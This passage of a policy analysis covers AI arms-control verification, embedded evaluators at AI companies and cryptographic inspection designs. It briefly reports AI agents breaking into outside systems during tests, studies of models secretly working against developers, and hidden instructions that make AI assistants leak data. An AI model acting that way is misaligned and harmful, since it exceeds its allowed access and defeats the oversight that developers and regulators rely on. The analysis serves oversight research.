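China's requests also fit with caution about exposure. Agreeing on definitions of risk or adding countries to the talks would reveal nothing about its models or factories. Mandatory incident reports would reveal more, but for now probably more about the United States than about China. The best-known incidents of 2026 happened at American companies. At OpenAI, for example, agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. China would learn about American accidents while reporting few of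 its own. If Chinese models became as capable as American ones, or if Chinese companies have hidden accidents, the same rule would require China to reveal much more.

The November chip rules probably give China more reason to hide its hardware, because inspectors who found rented chips abroad would show the Commerce Department where to enforce the rules. Inspection would be less risky for China if the United States promised not to use the findings for export controls, but Beijing would have little reason to trust that promise while the controls keep tightening.

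### Offers that would separate the motives

Neither government has agreed to a limit on AI that inspectors could check, so their refusals and proposals so far don't show how each would treat a real inspection. Their responses to specific offers would be better evidence. The table lists what a government with each motive would probably accept and refuse.

| Motive | Would probably accept | Would probably refuse |
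|---|---|---|
| United States: protect its methods | A limit that inspectors check without seeing code, data or training logs | The same limit with access to training records |
| United States: hide a smaller lead than it claims | A count of its chips | A test of its unreleased models, even one that reports only a score |
| United States: avoid slowing down | Checks on safeguards, with no limit on training | Any limit on training, however well inspectors could check it |
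| China: slow the leader | A cap that affects only the largest American training runs | A deal that adds inspections but lets the United States continue at full speed |
| China: avoid a permanent second place | A limit that starts after it has caught up | A cap that starts now, even with no inspectors |
| China: hide its chips and suppliers | A limit that satellites or tests of published models can check | A count of its chips by serial number |

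A government could have several of these motives at once, and its officials could have different ones. An offer would also have to be serious, because governments can easily praise a proposal that will never reach a vote or a signature. The most useful offer to Washington would be a limit on training with inspections that reveal only whether it is complying. If Washington still refused, secrecy could not be the main reason. The equivalent offer to Beijing would be a limit that lets it catch up first but requires a full count of its chips from the start.

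The incident channel may provide evidence sooner than any such offer. If an American model broke into a Chinese network, Washington would have to decide whether to send logs with its explanation, and Beijing would face the same choice after an accident of its own. The first government to send logs would be accepting a small inspection when it badly wanted the other side to believe it.

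## AI companies and outside evaluators

While the United States and China were still working out what their AI dialogue should cover, two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, let outside researchers into their offices. The two were generally seen as the leading developers that autumn, and they have accepted more inspection than Google, Meta or xAI. It is less clear whether they did so because they were ahead.

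### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that every frontier company host a team of these evaluators. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and study how it trains its models as well as how the finished models behave. Bank regulators similarly sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for anyone else.

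Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied the same day that giving evaluators employee-like access was a great idea and that "we will do the same", according to The Guardian's *We must slow the pace*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, made no such promise, though he wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could hold back new abilities from release, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported.

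The two companies that had made promises then negotiated over the terms. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals.

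On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

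Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's access later.

METR published its first results under the new terms on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator that needed Anthropic's approval might have found the second conclusion harder to publish.

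In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore had to trust METR for much of the reasoning. The evidence about risk was largely the same information that would help a rival, because both concerned how well AI does AI research.

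### What OpenAI has carried out

OpenAI had already tried outside inspection on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on devices that never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions.

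On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.
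- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is training by trial and reward.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These are serious projects, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But the projects fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's proposal. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which is a weaker standard than Altman's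 promise, and did not mention the promise. It plans a broader second stage with Transluce in early 2027, so the pilots may lead to something closer to what Altman promised.

OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers in October. A spokesperson said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believe OpenAI fired them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an evaluator less.

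### The White House accord and the European code

On 29 September Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Nobody can enforce it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) prints its four commitments: each company will monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee these measures. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called the accord "a significant positive step".

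The accord lets each company choose its own auditor and method, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*. A company could therefore comply by hiring a friendly firm to ask easy questions. Officials met on 3 December with the signatories, who agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

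The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, a year before the incidents that worried the industry. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter, which covers only the most powerful models, commits developers to using independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

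Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. Google warned when it signed that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rules on copyright. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures it thought went beyond the law. The Commission's first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

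| Company | EU code, 2025 | Employee-like access, September 2026 | White House accord | Carried out by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Committed first | Signed | METR team inside since October; two reports |
| OpenAI | Signed | Promised to match | Signed | July pilot; four limited agreements |
| Google | Signed | No matching promise reported | Signed | Work on outside tests with hidden questions |
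| Meta | Refused | No matching promise reported | Signed | Nothing comparable reported |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Musk agreed in general | Signed | Nothing comparable reported |

Google's entry in the last column shows a different kind of openness. Three Google DeepMind researchers describe tests in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Hiding the prompts stops a developer from preparing its model for them, but it doesn't let anyone examine how the developer trains the model or whether it keeps its promises.

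The table shows the most openness among the leading companies and the least among companies that were behind. Every company signed the accord, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Signing required so little that it is almost no evidence of how willing each company is to be inspected.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic made one of its commitments depend explicitly on being ahead. Its Responsible Scaling Policy lists the safeguards it must have in place as its models become more dangerous, and earlier versions committed it to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. OpenAI had adopted a similar exception in April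 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The reason for the change is that only a company with a lead can pause without falling behind. But the condition is hard to apply because a company has to know how far ahead it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic considers three months a significant lead, and that its best model is public and four months ahead of OpenAI's best public model. OpenAI might also have an unreleased model two months better than its public one. That would reduce Anthropic's lead to two months, so Anthropic could decide not to pause. If OpenAI has no such model, that decision would be a mistake, because the lead is still four months.

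If a competitor has an exaggerated idea of OpenAI's hidden strength, an inspection of OpenAI could correct it. METR now works with both companies, but its confidentiality terms would presumably stop it from telling one about the other. Left uncorrected, an exaggerated idea of a rival's strength might help the rival in a negotiation, but it can also remove a company's reason to slow down.

### Why the leaders went further

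The simplest explanation is that leaders can withstand scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the related argument that a company setting a good example can do more to get others to improve if it is in the lead. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can also set an example from second place or joint first, so this doesn't justify racing to get ahead.

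A company's ability to bear the burden of inspection doesn't fully explain its openness, because Anthropic accepted outside testing even when it was behind. In July 2023, Amodei (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had already submitted its models to independent evaluators. The commentator Ojha points out in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei argued for oversight when OpenAI was clearly ahead and has kept doing so now that Anthropic leads. However, evaluators learn much less from testing a finished model than from working inside the company, and Anthropic offered them that access only once it was near the top. Its promise to pause, unlike its support for outside tests, also came to depend on its rank.

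A more cynical explanation is that rules burden trailing companies more than leading ones. The cost of an audit doesn't grow in proportion to a company's size. A programme costing $20 million a year would take 4 percent of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $500 million, but only 0.1 percent if it is $20 billion. Partly for this reason, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply many of their duties only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but startups dispute that the exemption spares them, according to Lawfare.

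This explanation doesn't fit the five companies in the table well. Google and Meta are much richer than Anthropic and could easily pay for evaluators. Smaller companies such as Mistral signed the European code, although it required little of some of them because the safety chapter didn't apply to their models. A voluntary commitment also burdens only the company that makes it. The suspicion is more plausible when Amodei calls on governments to require the same of everyone, since a leader that wanted to hamper its rivals would do that too.

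Recent incidents gave leaders a more urgent reason. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had got into other organisations' systems. Amodei names the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for his proposal, and the two companies with the best-known incidents made the strongest promises. But outside testing was already routine. OpenAI said in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had worked with the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. In June 2026, before the attack, Amodei was calling for compulsory outside testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The incidents therefore probably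 explain the step from testing models to letting evaluators inside, but much less of the earlier openness.

They are also hard to separate from being ahead, because the companies with the most capable agents are the most likely to have agents that can break into something.

Customers, recruits and investors may reward openness as well. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies soon become more interested in it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a stock market listing. A good report from an evaluator could reassure buyers of its shares. But Google and Meta have been listed for years without offering comparable access. A listing also makes leaked secrets more damaging, which may be why the companies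 fought so hard over publication. Companies may be rewarded more for announcing an evaluator than for giving one real access.

In September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, and the two already ran a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR, which has no such business with Anthropic, got much deeper access a month later.

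Companies that release open weights have less to hide, but they still have training methods and data to protect, so they may not accept inspection more easily than others. Two such companies responded differently to the European code. Mistral signed it, while Meta, which made its name in AI with the open-weight Llama models, was the only company in the table to refuse. Meta objected to the legal obligations, so its refusal is weak evidence of whether it would let evaluators test a model.

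Five companies are too few to show which explanation is right. If two of the five make the stronger promise for reasons unrelated to their rank, the chance that they are the top two is one in ten, because five companies form ten possible pairs. That would be weak evidence even if the companies had decided independently, but Altman was answering Amodei. All five companies are also American. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so its culture could explain its behaviour as well as its rank does. A change of rank would be a better test. If Google took a clear lead and still kept evaluators outside, or Anthropic fell to third and kept METR's access as it is, being far enough ahead to bear the burden of inspection would look much less important.

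### How companies differ from states

A government can force a company to admit inspectors. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. In the United States, the June 2026 executive order set up only a voluntary system for the government to scrutinize models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But Congress could make it compulsory, and no company could lawfully expel the inspectors as Iraq did. A company that expects compulsory inspection has a reason to volunteer first and help shape the rules.

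Trade secrets have legal protection that state secrets lack. If an evaluator gave Anthropic's training method to OpenAI, Anthropic could sue both and ask a court to stop OpenAI from using it. The threat of a lawsuit is much less effective against a developer in China. It also doesn't stop rivals from using what they lawfully learn from a published report, which helps to explain why Anthropic let METR see so much and then redacted so much of what METR wrote.

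Companies can also use contracts with evaluators to limit what an inspection reveals. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having their own staff observe evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. According to Boero, METR's team at Anthropic is bound by contract and kept separate from colleagues. These terms address the leader's fear of helping its rivals more directly than most arms control treaties could, because the evaluators don't work for a rival.

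The contract also gives the company power over the evaluator, because the company chooses the evaluator, sets the scope and can decline to renew. Some existing contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. METR wants developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about what evaluators couldn't see. An evaluator that depends on one company's goodwill for its next project may not insist on these terms.

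Competition law makes agreement harder for companies than for governments. It restricts deals between rival companies to hold back their products, but would not apply to two governments that agreed to slow down. Amodei accepts that some ways of coordinating the pace of AI would need government support.

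## Inspection designs that change what each side loses

In early 1963 Moscow offered Washington three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 30 suspicious tremors a year, that inspectors choose among them at random, and that a visit always reveals the truth. If one tremor were a hidden test, inspectors would have a 10 percent chance of finding it with three visits and 23 percent with seven. If five were hidden tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 43 percent with three visits and 76 percent with seven. The number of visits therefore mattered more for catching a series of tests than for catching one.

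Moscow accepted visits in principle but wanted them to be voluntary. Coe and Vaynman quote a description of the Soviet view that compulsory visits would collect information irrelevant to a test ban, "in short, espionage". Daley points out that the two governments also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, so the disagreement over four visits was only part of the problem. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, where verification required visits. Both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

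### The factory gate

The dispute of 1963 was largely about how many visits to allow. In the talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, negotiators instead changed what a visitor could see. The treaty eliminated both countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles. Because the missiles' mobile launchers could move at night and escape satellites, the United States proposed during the talks that inspections be allowed "anytime, anywhere", with almost unlimited access to any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused because it expected the inspectors to study its other weapons.

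The Americans then backed away from their own proposal. Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in the United States, and could have learned about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviets could have demanded to see a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections. Coe and Vaynman place the proposal in the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, but the press reports they cite on the American debate date from 1987, when an agreement looked likely.

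A government risks little by proposing inspections it expects its rival to refuse, and the United States sometimes did this on purpose during the Cold War. By April 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was also proposing highly intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman suspect that some Soviet proposals were bluffs too.

Under the final treaty, inspectors could visit agreed sites at short notice and monitor the gate of one missile factory on each side. The Soviet factory made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed but which looked much like the banned SS-20. The two missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. American engineers devised an X-ray sensor for the factory exit that could measure the second stage without opening the missile's canister. Inspectors could then tell whether a banned missile was leaving while learning almost nothing else about the SS-25.

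The Americans came to see the risk as mild because Soviet visitors would see far fewer places. In return, they accepted that the Soviets could hide some violations. Several Soviet agencies reviewed the old fears of inspection and found them exaggerated. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, the chief of the general staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the disorder in Soviet divisions in Europe. The politicians, who already suspected the military of hiding its failings, outvoted him.

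Limiting the sites mainly protected the Americans, who led in stealth technology, while the sensor mainly protected the Soviets' permitted missile. Both sides remained suspicious, and Soviet officials later complained that the scanner was taking images several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

An AI agreement would need something comparable to the sensor. A forbidden training run has no second stage to measure, and it may use the same chips as a permitted one.

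### An inspector from neither side

Coe and Vaynman imagine a third-party inspector who has all the access needed and reports only whether a state is complying. In principle, this removes the trade-off between assurance and exposure. The IAEA is a partial example. Baker and colleagues note that it checks compliance and mostly leaves enforcement to states.

Coe and Vaynman see two reasons why states might not trust such a monitor. It might be partial and fail to report cheating it found, which would harm the side relying on its reports. A rival might also infiltrate it and learn the inspected side's secrets, as the United States reportedly did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq, whose rulers had reason to fear a coup. The side ahead in AI would probably worry more about infiltration, because one spy on the inspection team could steal a training method.

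Software might be a better inspector than a person. Scher and Thiergart think an AI system trusted by both sides could check complicated claims about a model without revealing anything else, though they say this depends on favourable developments in AI. The system could read a developer's code and logs on a sealed computer, print "compliant" or "not compliant", and then have its memory erased. A human inspector would remember what they read and could be bribed or threatened by an intelligence service.

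Running an AI inspector in a sealed computer protects against infiltration better than against bias. The side ahead has probably built the most capable inspector, and the side behind would have no reliable way to rule out hidden behaviour in it. Each side could run its own model on the same evidence, and the sealed computer could call in people if the two disagreed. But the side behind would then depend on a weaker inspector, and either side could stall the process by building one that always objected. An open-weight model that both sides had studied would be fairer, but perhaps less able to spot a clever violation.

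The inspected party also writes most of what the AI inspector reads and could hide instructions in it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites demonstrations that a specially written email or website can make a poorly protected AI assistant reveal private data.

In recent tests, AI agents were far from keeping secrets dependably. *CredLeakBench* (2026) measures how often they leak credentials, such as passwords, while doing ordinary tasks. Guidance to verify web domains reduced leaks and improved task completion in five of seven models. GPT-5-mini's leakage fell by 49.5 percentage points, and it completed 23.4 points more of its tasks. A policy for using a credential store reduced Gemini 3.6 Flash's leakage by 10.5 points, but its task completion fell by 56.3 points. An AI inspector with that trade-off would leak less mainly because it completed fewer inspections.

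*PrivacyPeek* (2026) includes 44 cases in which the material carries a confidentiality notice. Seven of ten agents did worse on these cases by at least one of two leakage measures. One case changes an agent's rate by about 2.3 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

Neither test involved arms control or a sealed computer. An AI inspector that can print only one of two answers has far fewer ways to leak information than an agent that can browse the web and send messages, so its trustworthiness would depend heavily on the computer it runs on.

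### Checking a run without seeing it

Cryptographers have worked for decades on ways to compute on private data so that an outsider can trust the result without seeing the data. Lawfare explains that under a treaty, China could run an agreed program on its own records, and the United States would see only the result but could be certain that China had used the right program and records.

The basic tool is a cryptographic commitment. A computer turns a file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and the owner hands over only the hash. If the owner later produces the file, anyone can check that it gives the same hash, and the owner can't find a different file that does. The owner adds a random number to the file before hashing it, because otherwise a rival could hash every likely entry, such as "20,000 chips", and see which one matched.

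The same method works for a long list. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one is left. The owner can then reveal a single entry and prove that it was on the list all along, without revealing the others. For a list of about a million entries, the proof needs only 20 other hashes.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in June 2026, applies these ideas to existing data centres. Simplified, the check has five steps:

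1. Engineers attach taps to the data centre's network. The taps send the other side signed hashes of the traffic, and the traffic itself stays with the owner.
2. The owner stores the data and declares what the chips were doing.
3. The other side later picks moments at random and asks the owner to account for them.
4. The owner loads the relevant data into a sealed computer, which checks the data against the hashes and repeats the calculation on several different machines.
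5. The sealed computer reports the result in a format that both sides agreed in advance, and the operators wipe its memory.

A few hundred random checks can be enough to catch a secret project. If the project used 1 percent of the recorded chip time and inspectors checked 300 random moments, they would have about a 95 percent chance of catching it (1 − 0.99^300). If it used 0.1 percent, the chance would be about 26 percent. An honest owner would reveal little more than 300 reports that the data matched.

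The taps can't cover a data centre that inspectors don't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a similar way of hashing traffic, but explicitly does not address hidden computing or whether a declared workload follows the rules.

The two sides also have to decide where to put the sealed computer. In *Verifying Rules on Large-Scale NN Training via Compute Monitoring* (2023), an early proposal for checking large training runs through their chips, Shavit suggested doing the sensitive work on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues likewise propose a data centre that both sides have verified, along with special-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres. Each side could bring its own machines, so a false result would require tampering with both sets.

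A leader would still worry about sending its weights and code there. Confidential computing is meant to protect them. The chip keeps the data encrypted except inside a protected area, and issues a signed statement of which program it ran. Cloud companies already sell this to customers who share hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that such products still fall well short of hardware that could resist a government with physical access, though the gap is narrowing.

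With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner could prove mathematically that a claim about a training run was true without revealing anything else, so the weights would never have to leave the owner's site. Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient for training runs. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that a system could be ready in about 36 months and add less than 10 percent to the cost of training. Their design is still a blueprint with 13 open problems. The June working paper would rely on repeated calculation and physical monitoring until such proofs are practical.

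Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought current methods could prove which version of a model is running. Harack and colleagues are more cautious about verification as a whole, judging that states can't verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when they try to confirm that a country is dismantling real warheads. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) reports that fear of leaks has kept such checks out of practical use for more than fifty years. Researchers have designed devices that measure a warhead and display only "valid" or "invalid". *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) tests a method that reveals nothing beyond that result as long as the inspected country follows the procedure. If the country cheats,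 it may leak its own secrets, which gives it a further reason not to cheat.

These techniques would mainly help the leader, whose most valuable secrets are weights and methods. They do less for a laggard that wants to hide how many chips it has or where it got them, because inspectors must know about a data centre before they can tap its network.

### What the inspectors keep

Daley thinks it isn't enough for inspectors to promise to ignore what they aren't supposed to see. He proposes a requirement called filterability, under which the parties must be able to separate the answer about compliance from everything else. The inspected side must also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A technical body would test how much information each method leaks, including when a rival asks repeatedly or combines the answers with other data.

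Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he calls it "conjecture" that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile government.

Repeated questioning is a particular problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies AI systems that answer questions under cross-examination while trying to protect hidden information, and finds that even accurate transcripts can add up to substantial disclosure. Ending inspections early can also reveal information, because if a developer does so whenever the questions get close to a new method, the pattern of interruptions points to the method.

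Joint testing might establish how much information an inspection system leaks before governments have to rely on it. After the 1963 talks failed to produce a comprehensive test ban, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators used some of its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley warns that AI negotiators can't wait that long.

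### What a yes-or-no answer gives away

Inspection can reveal who is ahead even if no confidential information leaks. Suppose an agreement requires each side to declare any training run above 10^27 operations, without describing the model's abilities, and only the leader has enough chips for one. When the leader declares a run, the laggard learns that its rival is building something it can't match. The leader, in turn, learns that the laggard is still behind if months pass without a declaration.

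The amount revealed depends on what the other side expected. If a rival thinks there is a probability p that the answer will be yes, the answer gives it on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. At 50 percent that is one full bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can carry. At 99 percent it is about 0.08 bits, because the rival was almost sure already. Twelve unpredictable monthly answers could carry 12 bits, enough to distinguish 4,096 different patterns of training.

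The parties could set the monitoring threshold low enough that both sides regularly cross it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those between 10^22 and 10^24. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Developers in both countries could therefore reach the monitored range, so declaring a run in it would reveal little about which side is ahead.

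The leader would lose a lot under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. They acknowledge that it would give up the American technological lead and might leak sensitive information. It would also expose the hardware of the side behind, because it would ban any group of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored sites.

If the agreement only sets a cap, a monitor could issue one statement covering both sides, such as "nobody exceeded the cap". While everyone complies, the statement doesn't reveal how far below the cap each side is. This mainly helps a laggard that wants to look closer to the leader than it is, but it also helps a leader hide a large advantage. It doesn't work for Daley's agreement, in which the sides warn each other of large runs, because the purpose there is to tell the rival who is training.

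### Equal inspections or unequal ones

The same inspection rules can harm one side much more than the other. In an invented example, a check of training records hurts the leader more because it exposes its methods, while a chip count hurts the laggard more because it exposes its suppliers.

| | Cost to the leader | Cost to the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| One check of training records | 4 | 1 |
| One chip count | 1 | 4 |
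| Equal deal: each side accepts 10 of both | 50 | 50 |
| Scaled deal: each side accepts 15 of the kind it minds less and 5 of the other | 35 | 35 |

Each side accepts 20 checks under either deal, and each loses 30 percent less under the scaled one. However, the checks aren't interchangeable. Counting the leader's chips 15 times doesn't show what the chips calculated, so a laggard worried about a secret training run would get less assurance from the same number of checks. Each side would also have a reason to exaggerate how much it loses from a check.

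Which side gains from scaled inspections depends on the rule. If the rule limits training methods, inspectors mostly need records, so scaling would mainly relieve the leader. If the rule limits the number of chips, scaling would mainly relieve the laggard. Equal inspections are easier to defend at home, which is probably why the INF Treaty put monitors at one factory gate in each country.

### Reporting later

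Some secrets lose their value with time, so revealing them later can do less harm. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed a way for a country to declare all its military sites at the start of an agreement without immediately revealing them. The country hands over cryptographic commitments to the full list, then reveals entries in stages as inspections and negotiations progress. It can't change an entry later without being detected, because the new entry wouldn't match the original commitment.

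An AI developer could do the same with its training records. It would commit to them during the run and open them after a year, when a method that gave it a seven-month lead would probably no longer give it an advantage. This mainly helps the leader. It helps a laggard only with weaknesses it expects to fix within the year, such as poor factory yields. A smuggling route that is still in use would be just as vulnerable a year later.

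Delay also weakens the check, since inspectors who open a record a year late can't stop the run it describes. The parties could promptly report that a run took place and how large it was, and delay only the details of how the developer did it. But inspectors enforcing a rule about methods would need those details early.

### Revealing a weakness only to a rival that has bound itself

An inspected side would worry less about exposure if its rival had already committed not to exploit what the inspection revealed. DiGiovanni and Clifton work out how this might operate between computer programs that can read each other's commitments.

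In their example, a strong country refuses inspectors because they would also find its weak point. Suppose the country and a rival are disputing territory worth 100. The strong country would win a war 60 percent of the time, and war would cost each side 10, so war is worth 50 to the strong country and 30 to the rival. But the rival thinks the country is probably weak and offers it less than 50. Admitting inspectors would prove the country's strength and lead the rival to offer 50, but it would also let the rival attack the weak point, which would gain the rival 8 and cost the strong country 25. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two sides fight.

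Suppose each country hands its decision to a program, and neither can change its program afterwards. The strong country's program reveals everything if the rival's program commits to leaving the weak point alone and to a split of 55 for the strong country and 45 for the rival. Otherwise it reveals nothing and fights. The rival gets 45 by committing and 30 by refusing, so it commits, and the strong country gets 55 instead of 50.

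DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version of this result. With such programs, rivals can reach any feasible division that gives each side at least what it could secure if the others punished it without revealing their own secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how to build the programs so that they don't wait forever for each other to go first. They acknowledge that current systems lack these abilities.

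A simpler version already exists as a research design. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, study a system in which AI agents for an inventor and an investor negotiate inside protected hardware. If they don't reach a deal, the hardware deletes whatever the inventor disclosed, so the inventor's agent can safely explain the whole invention. But an AI agent can't tell by itself whether it is inside protected hardware, and has to rely on the evidence someone gives it. A rival that faked the evidence could get the secrets without giving anything in return.

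Deletion is less useful once the two sides reach a deal, because the other side then keeps what it learned. A laggard could reveal its chip suppliers in return for a promise not to cut them off, and it would notice if the leader broke the promise. A leader that revealed a training method in return for a promise not to copy it might never find out if the laggard copied it anyway. Conditional disclosure therefore mainly helps the laggard, unless the leader can keep its methods inside a sealed computer even after a deal.
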